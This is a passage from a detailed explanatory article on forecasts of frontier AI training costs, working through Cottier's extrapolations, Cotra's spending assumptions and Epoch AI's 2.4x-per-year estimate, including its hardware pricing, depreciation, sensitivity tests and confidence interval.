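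2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032

Here 11.37 and 6.51 are the base-10 logarithms of the two costs. With a growth rate of 0.2, the same calculation gives 2047. The 90 percent intervals are 2031 to 2036 for the faster rate and 2035 to 2071 for the slower one. Rounding the slower rate alone accounts for about four of the fifteen years between the forecasts, since a rate of 0.24 would give 2043.

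Errors in the starting cost matter less. After considering outside estimates, Cottier suspected that the first method's estimates were about four times too low. Multiplying Minerva's cost by four makes the first date just over a year earlier and the second three years earlier.

Cottier called both dates naive extrapolations and preferred a forecast that starts from a cost of $380 million at the beginning of 2025 (90 percent interval $55 million to $1.5 billion), which allows for likely underestimates. At an assumed growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, the cost reaches $233 billion in 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062.

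### The best guess for future growth

The 0.2 in that last forecast is Cottier's judgment of which constant growth rate would best predict the cost of training the first transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It is not the measured slope of the large-scale line. In making this judgment, Cottier drew on a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

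Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI (TAI). The estimate required a forecast of spending, which Epoch AI summarized in a guide to the report. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years, and never exceed 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Doubling every two years means growing 1.4 times, or 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM), per year.

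Cotra reasoned backward from what companies could pay. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. The leading companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, had market values approaching $1 trillion, and could perhaps borrow up to half their market value. One of them might therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040 on a project to build transformative AI. The final training run would account for only part of this spending, so Cotra put it at $100 billion. The 1 percent cap was based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

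Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling every 2.3 years, so the two-year figure is approximate. Cotra expected a slowdown because she thought even rich laboratories would find it noticeably harder to raise money and justify the expense beyond about $1 billion per run.

Cottier arrived at 0.2 in three steps:

1. A mixture of the measured rates for all systems and for large-scale systems gave 0.39 OOM per year (90 percent interval 0.13 to 0.55).
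2. At that rate, a training run would cost $200 billion by 2035. Cottier thought this more than 10 percent likely but not more than 50 percent, and also found Cotra's slowdown and CSET's argument about unsustainable costs persuasive. A cut of 25 percent brought the rate to 0.29, which Cottier rounded to 0.3.
3. Deferring more strongly to Cotra, Cottier cut the original 0.39 by half instead, which gave 0.2 (90 percent interval 0.1 to 0.3).

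Cottier said the size of both cuts was based on intuition rather than a principled calculation. Cotra's forecast and the large-scale slope were both inputs to the result, so it cannot independently support either.

Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of 1.6 times per year was not a forecast for the mid-2020s. Cottier expected that growth would at some point exceed 0.3 OOM (about 2 times) per year over a shorter period of two to five years, once AI began to have a visible effect on the economy and investment rose.

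Other forecasters at the time expected even less growth. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024. Their forecasts implied that this cost would double every 8.4 years from then to 2050, or grow about 9 percent a year. According to Hadshar, the 2024 figure was already too low in 2023. Cotra also came to think in 2022 that a $1 billion run by 2025 was a little less likely, because technology shares had fallen.

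GPT-4, released two months after Cottier's report, provided an early test. If Minerva cost four times the first method's estimate, or $13 million, then the most expensive run of March 2023 would have cost $29 million with growth of 0.49 OOM per year, or $18 million with growth of 0.2. A later estimate for GPT-4, made by a somewhat different method, is $40 million. That is above both projections and so shows no sign of the slowdown, though one model can't settle a growth rate.

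Epoch AI has since replaced the 2023 report and added a notice that directs readers to its *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, which estimates that costs have grown 2.4 times per year since 2016. Cottier's first step gave almost the same rate, 0.39 OOM or 2.5 times per year, before the two downward adjustments.

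## How the 2024 study arrived at 2.4 times per year

For the 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues priced the hardware behind each model, including the TPUs that the 2023 report had left unpriced, and added servers, networking and electricity. They then fitted a line to the costs of 41 frontier models.

### Choosing the models

The models come from Epoch AI's database of notable machine learning models, which had 796 entries when the first version of the study appeared. A model counts as notable if it advanced the state of the art on a benchmark, received at least 1,000 citations, reached a million monthly users or had similar historical importance. Cottier and colleagues kept the 276 models that had a training compute estimate and came out between October 2015, which Sevilla and colleagues give as the start of the large-scale era, and December 2023.

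Most of the 276 models were far from the frontier. Cottier and colleagues next kept only those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute on the day they were released. This threshold rises as developers train larger models, but a model that met it at release stays in the sample. They could estimate the cost of 41 such models, or about five for each year of data.

The 2024 study used a top-ten ranking because it depends less on which other models are in the database. The large-scale category in the 2023 report compared each system with the average, so adding small academic models could change which large ones qualified. A top-ten rule only requires the database to include the largest models. It can still miss a large model whose developer disclosed too little for anyone to estimate its compute.

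Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) republishes the cost estimates, along with some for newer models. The early entries include the speech recognizer DeepSpeech2, the image classifier Xception and several versions of AlphaGo. Most of the later ones are language models, such as GPT-3, PaLM and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. All costs are in 2023 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index, so the study's growth rate excludes inflation.

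### Pricing a cluster

Cottier and colleagues collected 142 prices for 24 types of chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for cloud rental. For a GPU, they took the earliest purchase price they could find and applied two mark-ups.

The first factor covers the rest of the server: ordinary processors, memory, the links between chips, and the manufacturer's margin. Cottier and colleagues calculated it by dividing the price of Nvidia's DGX server, which contains eight GPUs, by the price of eight separate GPUs. The result was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. They used the average, 1.64, for other chips. Where only a server price was available, they divided it by the number of GPUs and did not apply the factor.

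The second mark-up covers the network that connects the servers. In a cost breakdown of an Nvidia H100 cluster, networking made up 19 percent of the total. Dividing the server cost by 0.81, or multiplying it by about 1.23, adds that share. For an A100 at its 2020 price of $15,000, the two steps give

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip.

The mark-ups double the price of the chip. Cottier and colleagues used 19 percent for every cluster, although the real share varies with cluster size and design. They did not count interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware.

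### Estimating what a TPU costs Google

This procedure doesn't work for TPUs because Google has never sold them. Excluding TPUs would have removed much of the study's data, since 22 of the 45 models in the first version relied on estimated TPU costs. Cottier and colleagues therefore made a low and a high estimate for each generation of the chip.

The low estimate for Google's fourth-generation TPU starts from the estimated cost of manufacturing a comparable product, the H100, which is $8,665 including its share of the server. That figure is then adjusted for the TPU's speed and release date. The TPU has 28 percent of the H100's speed, but it came out earlier, when computing cost more, which raises the figure by a factor of 1.48. The result is about $3,570 with the server share and $2,200 for the chip alone. This is probably too low, because it ignores the cost of designing the chip, Google's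 smaller production runs and the involvement of Broadcom, which helps design TPUs.

The high estimate is the price Google might have charged if it had sold the TPU, based on the prices of Nvidia GPUs of similar speed and age. It is probably too high, because Nvidia's prices include a profit margin that Google doesn't pay on its own chips. The final figure is the geometric mean of the high and low estimates (the square root of their product).

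| Chip | From manufacturing cost | From GPU prices | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | $2,650 | $11,263 | $5,463 |
| TPU v2 | $2,619 | $9,752 | $5,054 |
| TPU v3 | $2,591 | $10,742 | $5,276 |
| TPU v4 | $2,203 | $12,119 | $5,176 |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 4 to 5.5, so their mean is a compromise between two weak estimates. The mean also makes TPUs look very cheap. With the standard mark-ups, a TPU v4 costs about $10,500, a third as much as an A100, which is only slightly faster. This is one reason the first version of the study put Gemini Ultra at $30 million and GPT-4 at $40 million, even though Gemini Ultra took more compute to train.

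The study's estimated TPU prices stay near $5,000 in every generation, while its GPU prices rise from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. The fitted growth rate is higher when models trained on TPUs are excluded.

### Charging a run for lost value

To estimate how much of a cluster's value a run uses up, Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. They took the rate from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which found that the price-performance of 33 machine learning chips improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate, a chip keeps 72 percent of its value after one year and half after just over two.

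The calculation has two steps. The first finds what the cluster is worth when training begins:

starting value = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The second charges the run for part of that value:

cost of the run = starting value × training time in years × 0.14 × ln 10

Multiplying 0.14 orders of magnitude per year by ln 10 (about 2.303) gives 0.322, so the hardware loses value at a continuous rate of about 32 percent per year.

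Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips at $20,000 each, including servers and networking, and begins a 90-day training run one year later. (These figures are invented.) The cluster cost $200 million. Then:

starting value = $200 million ÷ 10^0.14 ≈ $144.9 million

cost of the run = $144.9 million × (90 ÷ 365) × 0.322 ≈ $11.5 million

The second step is an approximation, because it applies the initial rate of loss to the whole run. The exact exponential formula gives $11.1 million. Even for a year-long run, the approximation would put the cost at 32 percent of the starting value instead of 28 percent. Cottier and colleagues accepted this small error because the approximation requires only the total chip-hours. They could often calculate these from a model's training compute and the speed its chips achieved, even when they didn't know how many chips the developer had used or for how long.

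The formula in the first version of the paper includes a "depreciation factor" but does not show the ln 10. Using 0.14 for that factor gives $6.0 million for the hypothetical run, about half the correct amount.

The 2023 report spread the purchase price evenly over two years, which would put the cost of this run at $24.7 million. But that report counted only the price of the chips. Adding the mark-ups for servers and networking doubles the hardware price, which in this example roughly cancels the effect of changing how the price is spread over time.

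A chip's age in the formula runs from the date its type became available, regardless of when the developer bought it. That date is 90 days after launch for GPUs and the day of Google's announcement for TPUs. Cottier and colleagues usually had to estimate the start of training too. They counted back 60 days from publication to allow for evaluation and writing, then subtracted the training time, using the median of 33 days when they didn't know it.

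The cost estimate depends a good deal on the hardware's age. If GPT-4 trained for three months on hardware that had been available for 21 months, the $800 million cluster would have been worth $455 million when training began, and the run would have used up about $37 million of that. Electricity would bring the total close to the study's $40 million.

The rate of 0.14 still looks reasonable. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that these chips' speed at 32-bit precision had doubled every 1.67 years and their release prices every 5.03 years. Subtracting the price trend from the speed trend shows computing per dollar improving by about 0.12 OOM per year, or 0.15 at the 16-bit precision more common in AI training. Epoch AI's latest figure, for spending on AI chips since 2023, is 0.17.

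A chip's value may not fall as fast as price-performance improves. In the study's price data, an A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17 percent, while the formula would cut its value by almost half over two years. Two prices can't establish a rate, and the price of a new chip isn't the resale value of a used one, but the gap shows how much the method relies on its assumption about how quickly chips become obsolete. The method also assigns each run only the cost of its training hours, so it leaves out the cost of idle clusters.

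Cottier and colleagues ignored GPU breakdowns on the grounds that Nvidia's warranty covers them. One or two of the 384 GPUs used to train the language model BLOOM failed each week. Even if two GPUs had failed every week and every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years.

### Adding electricity

The energy term multiplies five quantities:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power per chip × share of that power used × data center overhead × electricity price

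Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs draw on average 75 percent of their rated power, which includes the rest of the server, and that TPUs draw 43 percent. Cooling and power distribution add 10 percent to the power draw in the data centers of the largest cloud companies and 25 percent elsewhere. For the electricity price, the study used the average that US industrial customers paid in the year the model came out.

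The hypothetical training run takes 21.6 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, lists an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. At 75 percent of that power, plus 10 percent overhead, the run uses about 22.7 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.8 million, which brings the total to $13.3 million.

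Across the models in the study, chips averaged 44 percent of the cost, the rest of the server 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

### The fitted rate and its two versions

A log-linear regression on the 41 costs gives growth of 2.4 times per year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The R-squared is 0.58, so a linear trend in release date accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The scatter around the line is large because the top-ten rule includes models of very different cost in the same year. Fits to cloud prices and to acquisition costs give similar rates.

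The first version of the paper, from May 2024, used up to 45 models and had an R-squared of 0.61. It reported the same growth rate of 2.4 times per year, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's summary page still shows those figures. The newer interval is narrower mainly because it uses a 90 percent confidence level. At that level, the first version's interval would also run from about 2.0 to 2.9.

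The cost of the most expensive models grew a little more slowly than the fitted line. In the first version, the most expensive model to date was AlphaGo Zero in 2017, at $600,000, and GPT-4 in 2023, at $40 million, which is growth of about 2.2 times per year. AlphaGo Zero is less of an outlier at $600,000 than at the 2023 report's $1.5 million.

### From GPT-4 to a $1 billion training run

The study's best-known forecast is that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and lets the cost grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. The start of 2027 is 3.8 years later:

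$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead gives quite different costs.

| Growth per year | Cost at the start of 2027 | Cost reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | $0.56 billion | November 2027 |
| 2.4 times | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| 2.9 times | $2.3 billion | March 2026 |

This range understates the uncertainty because it treats the $40 million as exact. Cottier and colleagues put the 90 percent range for a single GPU-trained model at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For GPT-4, that is $12 million to $160 million, which would grow to $0.3 billion to $4.5 billion by the start of 2027 at 2.4 times per year. GPT-4's cost is also harder to estimate than most models' costs. Epoch AI grades the model's compute estimate as speculative, the lowest of three confidence levels, because the training time and hardware come from secondhand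 reports.

The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is more likely to be too low than too high. Cottier and colleagues could compare their method with reported spending for only two models, and its estimates were lower for both. For OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, the amortized estimate was $0.7 million, while the developers' logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million. For BLOOM, the estimate was $0.8 million, while the final run's share of the project's grant was about $1.2 million. If the true cost of GPT-4 was twice the estimate, the $1 billion date would be nine and a half months earlier, in early 2026.

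Cottier and colleagues acknowledged that costs might reach the threshold sooner. They cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The study's trend gives about $190 million for the end of 2024.

A later estimate also lies above the trend. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at $490 million. It got that figure both by multiplying 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour and by adding hardware depreciation to power costs. If costs had grown 2.4 times per year from GPT-4, they would have reached about $305 million by then. Reaching $490 million required growth of 2.9 times per year, the top of the study's interval. However, this comparison uses only two models, and xAI's public statements about Grok 4's training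 were vague.

### Costs outside the estimate

The 2.4 rate leaves out experiments, failed attempts, researchers' pay, the cost of acquiring training data, and the data center buildings with their maintenance and staff.

Cottier and colleagues made fuller estimates for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their pay in company shares, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs. To cover experiments and other development work, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a median factor of 2.2, which raised GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. An outside estimate in *Report on frontier model training* puts GPT-4's total cost at half a billion dollars, based partly on leaks that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022. That sum includes company spending well beyond one model's final run.

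Leaving out staff costs probably had little effect on the estimated growth rate, because staff's share of the total cost hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, but spending on hardware also rose steeply. Cottier and colleagues warned against using so few models to predict the future share.

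## Sensitivity tests and confidence interval of the 2.4 estimate

The 2.4 estimate depends on assumptions about chip prices, depreciation, dates and which models count as frontier. Cottier and colleagues varied these one at a time and refitted the line. Most changes hardly affected the growth rate. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raised it to about 3, and one rule for choosing models lowered it.

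The two versions of the paper use slightly different samples. The intervals and R-squared values in this table come from the first version.

| Costs in the fit | Models (current version) | Times per year (current version) | Models (first version) | Times per year (first version, 95% interval) | R-squared (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 41 | 2.4 | 45 | 2.4 (2.0 to 3.1) | 0.61 |
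| Cloud prices | 36 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2) | 0.68 |
| Acquisition | 40 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.5 (2.0 to 3.0) | not given |
| Amortized, without TPU-trained models | 22 | 3.0 | 23 | 2.9 (2.3 to 3.8) | 0.77 |

The current version's text gives 2.9 for the fit without TPUs, but its table gives 3.0. The 2.9 is probably left over from the first version. The revision was also a small test of the result, since the main sample shrank by four models and no rate changed by more than 0.1.

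For the remaining tests, Cottier and colleagues described the effect on growth without giving a rate.

| Change | Average effect on costs | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of top 10 | not given | similar rate |
| The 20 percent of models furthest above the compute trend | not given | flatter trend |
| Depreciation of 0.10 OOM per year instead of 0.14 | 15 percent lower | no significant change |
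| Depreciation of 0.18 | 10 percent higher | no significant change |
| Depreciation of 0.30 | 30 percent higher | no significant change |
| More time between hardware purchase and training | 4 percent lower | none |
| Less time between purchase and training | 10 percent higher | none |

### Why most errors cancel out

The slope of a fitted line is

slope = sum of [(date − average date) × log cost] ÷ sum of [(date − average date)²]

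If every cost estimate is too low by the same factor, k, correcting the error adds log k to each logarithm. This moves the fitted line up by log k without changing its slope. The numerator of the slope formula changes by log k times the sum of (date − average date), and that sum is always zero because the differences from the average cancel out.

For example, doubling the costs of all five invented models from the first section adds 0.30 to each logarithm. The distances from the middle year are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the top of the fraction changes by 0.30 × (−2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 0, and the growth rate is still 2.4.

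The growth rate can be fairly reliable even when the cost estimates are not. For example, one hardware expert told Cottier and colleagues that networking makes up 10 to 20 percent of a cluster's cost. The share chosen from that range affects the estimated cost of GPT-4, but not the growth rate if the share is the same for every cluster.

A proportional error in the cost estimates affects the growth rate only if it changes over time. If the estimates are too low by a factor that is multiplied by g each year, the true slope is steeper than the fitted one by log g. An understatement that doubled over the study's eight years would add 0.30 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.04 orders of magnitude per year, raising the growth rate from 2.4x to 2.6x per year. The understatement would have to grow sixfold over the same period to raise the rate to 3.0x.

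Errors that vary from model to model but are unrelated to the date add scatter, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

### Depreciation and dates

Cottier and colleagues based their depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year on a price-performance trend with a 90 percent interval of 0.10 to 0.18, and they tested both ends of that interval. They also tested 0.30 as an extreme case, based on a claim that a single GPU's speed at running AI models had improved 1,000-fold in a decade.

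A higher rate has two opposing effects on cost. The hardware has lost more of its value by the time training begins, but the run then uses up a larger share of what is left. For a depreciation rate r and hardware of a given age, the hardware cost changes by the factor

(r ÷ 0.14) × 10^(−(r − 0.14) × age in years)

If the hardware has been available for 1.5 years when training begins, the calculated factor is 0.82 for a rate of 0.10, 1.12 for 0.18 and 1.23 for 0.30. Cottier and colleagues, who also include electricity, found average changes equivalent to factors of 0.85, 1.10 and 1.30.

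The first part of the formula is the same for every model, so it cannot affect growth. The second part can affect it only if developers train on steadily older or newer hardware. If the average age of the hardware rose from one year to two over the eight years, the second part would change from 0.14 to 0.30 OOM. This would lower the slope by 0.16 ÷ 8 = 0.02 OOM per year and the growth rate from 2.4 to 2.3.

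These tests apply one depreciation rate to the whole period. A changing rate would affect the growth estimate more, but still not by much. If hardware lost value at 0.10 OOM per year at the start and 0.18 at the end, the correction would go from a 15 percent reduction to a 10 percent increase. Over eight years, that change would add about 0.014 OOM per year, raising the estimate from 2.4 to about 2.5.

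Cottier and colleagues also tested their assumptions about dates, which affect how much value hardware loses before training starts. To lengthen this period, they removed the assumed 90-day gap between a GPU's launch and its delivery and moved the default start of training 15 days later. To shorten it, they extended the gap to 180 days and moved the default start 60 days earlier. The first test added up to 105 days, in which hardware loses about 9 percent of its value at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. Average costs fell by only 4 percent, probably because the gap never applied to TPUs and some training dates were already known.

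### How independent the three cost methods are

The amortized and cloud-price growth rates are close, which seems to strongly support the 2.4 rate. Their difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

For the cloud-price estimates, Cottier and colleagues matched each model with a rental price for its type of chip. They used Google Cloud prices for Google's labs and Microsoft Azure prices for OpenAI, choosing prices from as close as possible to the estimated date when the developer obtained the hardware. They used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below list prices. When no price matched, they used one from another date or for a similar chip.

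Both methods multiply a price per chip-hour by the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement is evidence only about the prices. The number of chip-hours is often an estimate too, and Cottier and colleagues considered it accurate only within a factor of three. If the estimates became increasingly too high or too low over the years, both growth rates would be wrong by the same amount.

Acquisition cost doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so it offers a more independent comparison. However, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models had grown by a factor of 1.53 per year since 2018. If acquisition costs grew by a factor of 2.5 per year and training time by 1.53, amortized costs should have grown by a factor of about 3.8 per year, not 2.4.

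Aging hardware can't account for the difference. At the study's depreciation rate, the chips would have to be about 1.4 years older at the start of training with each passing year. The figures more likely differ because they cover different models and periods, since the cost study begins in late 2015 and the training-time trend in 2018. Whatever the reason, the match between 2.4 and 2.5 is weaker confirmation than it appears.

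### Leaving out models trained on TPUs

Excluding TPU-trained models changed the estimated growth rate more than any other test with a published rate, and the increase was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Cottier and colleagues noted that the costs of these models are less certain because they had to estimate what TPUs cost Google. Growth may be faster without these models because the estimated TPU prices are wrong in a way that changes over time, or because TPU-trained models follow a different trend.

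The estimated TPU prices are suspiciously flat, at about $5,000 for every generation from 2015 to 2021. This flatness comes from the method rather than from observations of Google's spending. The manufacturing-cost estimate scales the cost of an H100 by the TPU's relative speed, then adjusts for the higher price of computing in earlier years. From the first generation to the fourth, speed rose more than fivefold, from 5 to 28 percent of an H100's, while the date adjustment fell about sevenfold, from 10.66 to 1.48. The two changes nearly cancel, so the estimated cost stays almost the same.

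Nvidia's prices, by contrast, rose by 0.11 OOM per year between the P100 of 2016 and the A100 of 2020. TPU-trained models make up 19 of the 41 in the current sample. If the true cost of TPUs rose as fast as Nvidia's prices, and if the release dates of TPU-trained models are spread like those of the other models, correcting TPU prices would raise the overall slope by 19/41 of 0.11, or 0.05 OOM per year. The growth rate would rise to 2.7, about halfway from 2.4 to 3.0. This correction may be too large, since Nvidia's prices include profit margins that Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

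Cloud prices provide another check, because Google does rent out TPUs. Only 23 of the 45 models in the first version had no TPU costs, so at least 17 of its 40 cloud estimates must be for TPU-trained models. With rental prices instead of estimated production costs, growth was 2.6 times per year, closer to 2.4 than to 2.9. Some of the rental prices were substitutes, but this result also suggests that TPU pricing explains only part of the increase.

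The rest probably comes from the change of sample. Excluding TPU-trained models removes most Google and DeepMind models, including AlphaGo Zero, which was the most expensive model of 2017 by the study's estimate. Dropping an expensive early model makes the trend line steeper, even if the model's estimated cost was accurate.

Training compute data indicate how large this effect could be. Epoch AI estimated that frontier compute had grown 3.3 times per year since about 2018 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the data, and 4.2 times without them. Dividing these rates by price-performance growth of 1.38 times per year (0.14 OOM) gives cost growth of 2.4 and 3.0 times per year. These results match the study's two rates exactly, but this is partly luck because the periods and models differ. Still, excluding two unusual systems can change the estimated growth rate by as much as excluding TPUs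 did in Cottier and colleagues' study.

A cleaner test of how TPU prices affect the estimate would keep all 41 models and change only the prices, as the 2023 report did for its 48 systems trained on Nvidia GPUs.

### Choosing models by rank or by distance from the trend

Cottier and colleagues got similar cost growth rates when they kept the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10. Epoch AI's study of training compute also found that the cutoff made little difference. Compute grew by a factor of 5.15 to 5.44 per year from 2010 to May 2024 for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

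Similar results for different cutoffs are reassuring, but the samples overlap heavily because every model in the top 5 is also in the top 10 and the top 20. The test shows that the exact cutoff doesn't matter much, without showing that ranking models by compute is the right approach.

Selecting models by their distance from the trend gives a different estimate. This rule fits a line to the training compute of all notable models and keeps the 20 percent furthest above it, so the cutoff is a second line parallel to the first. But since 2010 the compute of frontier models has grown 5.3 times per year, compared with 4.1 times for all notable models, so the cutoff rises too slowly to follow the frontier. It is too high in the early years, when it excludes models that were among the largest of their time, and relatively low in the later years.

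A fixed minimum cost leaves only the exceptionally large early models, which raises the left end of the cost trend and flattens it. In the invented data, a minimum of $2 million removes only model A, the $1 million model from 2019. The slope through the other four models is 0.32 instead of 0.38, and growth falls from 2.4 to 2.1 times per year.

Epoch AI measured the effect by applying two selection rules to the same database of real compute data from 2010 to May 2024. Its older rule, which Sevilla and colleagues had used for large-scale models, selects models by how far they are above the average. That rule gives compute growth of 3.7 times per year (90 percent interval 3.4 to 4.0). The top-ten rule gives 5.3 times per year (4.9 to 5.7), and the two intervals do not overlap.

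The top-ten rule is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how many small models are in the database. But this is an argument about what "frontier" should mean, which statistical tests can't settle.

### Errors in single cost estimates

Cottier and colleagues also estimated how far off each model's cost estimate could be. They gave every input a plausible range, such as 1.3 to 2.1 for the mark-up from chip to server, drew random values from these ranges, and recalculated the cost many times. They expressed the range containing 90 percent of the simulated costs in multiples of the central estimate.

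| Cost | Models trained on GPUs | Models trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Amortized, with energy | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

Most of the uncertainty comes from chip prices and the number of chip-hours. Chip price estimates are accurate within a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs, and chip-hour estimates within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual factors. For GPUs, this gives a factor of about 3.7, which is close to the simulated range.

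These ranges are too wide for comparisons between individual models. The first version of the study estimated Gemini Ultra's cost at $30 million, with a range of $6 million to $150 million. GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, could have cost less than Gemini Ultra or several times more.

### Checks against BLOOM and OPT-175B

The simulated ranges depend on the authors' judgment about each input. A better test is to compare the estimates with what developers paid, but very few developers disclose both their costs and their computing resources. Cottier and colleagues found two usable cases, both from 2022.

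| Model | Cost based on developers' figures | Amortized estimate | Cloud-price estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $1.99 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience project trained on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports 1,082,990 GPU-hours on 384 A100 GPUs. Cottier and colleagues used a figure of 1,161,261 GPU-hours, which is 7 percent higher, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

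The cost is much less certain. The $1.2 million figure assigns 37.24 percent of the project's €3 million grant to the final run. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives that percentage as the final run's share of the project's electricity use, not its spending. The final run used only 31 percent of the project's GPU-hours (1.08 million of 3.46 million), but most of the other hours were on older, cheaper V100 chips. Weighting the hours by the chip prices in the cost study, $15,000 for an A100 and $11,458 for a V100, raises the share to about 37 percent. The allocation therefore looks reasonable, if the grant reflects the actual cost of the computing.

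BigScience's web page for the model first put the cost of training at the equivalent of $7 million to $15 million. A project member later replaced this with $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. In *Training cost estimate*, teven wrote that the change was meant to reflect equivalent cloud prices at that scale. A 37 percent share of the revised range is $0.7 million to $1.9 million. The amortized estimate falls near the bottom of this smaller range, and the cloud-price estimate falls just above it.

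The developers of OPT-175B recorded a running cost of $2,500 per hour in their logbook, and training took 793.5 hours, for a total of about $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate is 25 percent below that total, and the amortized estimate is 65 percent below it. Cottier and colleagues suggested that the cluster may have cost more per hour than they assumed, or that the logbook's round figure may have been too high.

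The two reported costs also imply different prices for the same type of chip in the same year. OPT-175B trained on 992 A100s at $2,500 per hour, or about $2.50 per chip-hour, while BLOOM's $1.2 million works out to $1.11 per chip-hour. A developer's reported cost depends on whether it reflects a public grant, an internal charge or a rental price. The two prices differ by a factor of more than two, which is as large as many of the errors the check is supposed to detect.

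The amortized estimate is lower in both cases, but two models from the same year are not enough to test the growth rate. That would require similar comparisons for models from different years, to show whether the understatement grew or shrank.

### Rebuilding the published interval

The confidence interval for the 2.4 rate can be recalculated from the slope, the R-squared and the number of models. In a regression with one explanatory variable, these determine the standard error:

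standard error = slope × √((1 − R²) ÷ (R² × (n − 2)))

The slope is 0.38 OOM per year, the R-squared is 0.58 and n is 41, so

standard error = 0.38 × √(0.42 ÷ (0.58 × 39)) ≈ 0.052

With 41 models, a 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.685 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This gives 0.38 plus or minus 0.087, or 0.29 to 0.47 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, which equals growth of 2.0 to 2.9 times per year. Cottier and colleagues published the same limits. The same formula reproduces the 95 percent intervals for the amortized, cloud-price and GPU-only fits in the first version of their paper to within about 0.01 OOM.

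The confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the estimated costs around a straight line. It does not separately account for uncertainty about chip prices, chip-hours or depreciation.

Some of the scatter around the trend line reflects uncertainty in the individual cost estimates. If the models were spread evenly over the eight years, a standard error of 0.052 in the slope would imply a typical distance from the line of about 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of six. The simulated errors in single costs have a standard deviation of 0.34 OOM for GPU-trained models and 0.42 OOM for TPU-trained ones. If these errors were independent, they would account for about a quarter of the variance around the line. Most of the rest would be real differences in cost between models in the top ten.

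### Errors outside the interval

The calculation treats the 41 cost estimates as independent, but many of their errors are shared. All models trained on the same generation of TPU are assigned the same estimated price for it, and estimates for models from one developer may share a wrong assumption about utilization. This dependence would make the published interval too narrow. As an illustration, if the 41 estimates carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the same slope and R-squared would give a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 3.3 times per year.

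A shared error that grows over time is worse because it shifts the whole interval. If TPU costs rose as fast as Nvidia's prices, the central estimate would move from 2.4 to 2.7 and the upper limit to about 3.3. Adding more models with the same pricing error would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The interval also excludes uncertainty about which models to include. Its half-width is 0.087 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Switching from the top-ten rule to the older distance rule changed the estimated growth rate of training compute by 0.16 OOM per year, almost twice as much. Leaving out TPU-trained models raises the estimated growth rate of costs by 0.10 OOM per year, to just above the interval's upper limit. The headline on Epoch AI's summary page gives "2 to 3x per year", which conveys the precision better than 2.4 does but is hardly wider than the interval.

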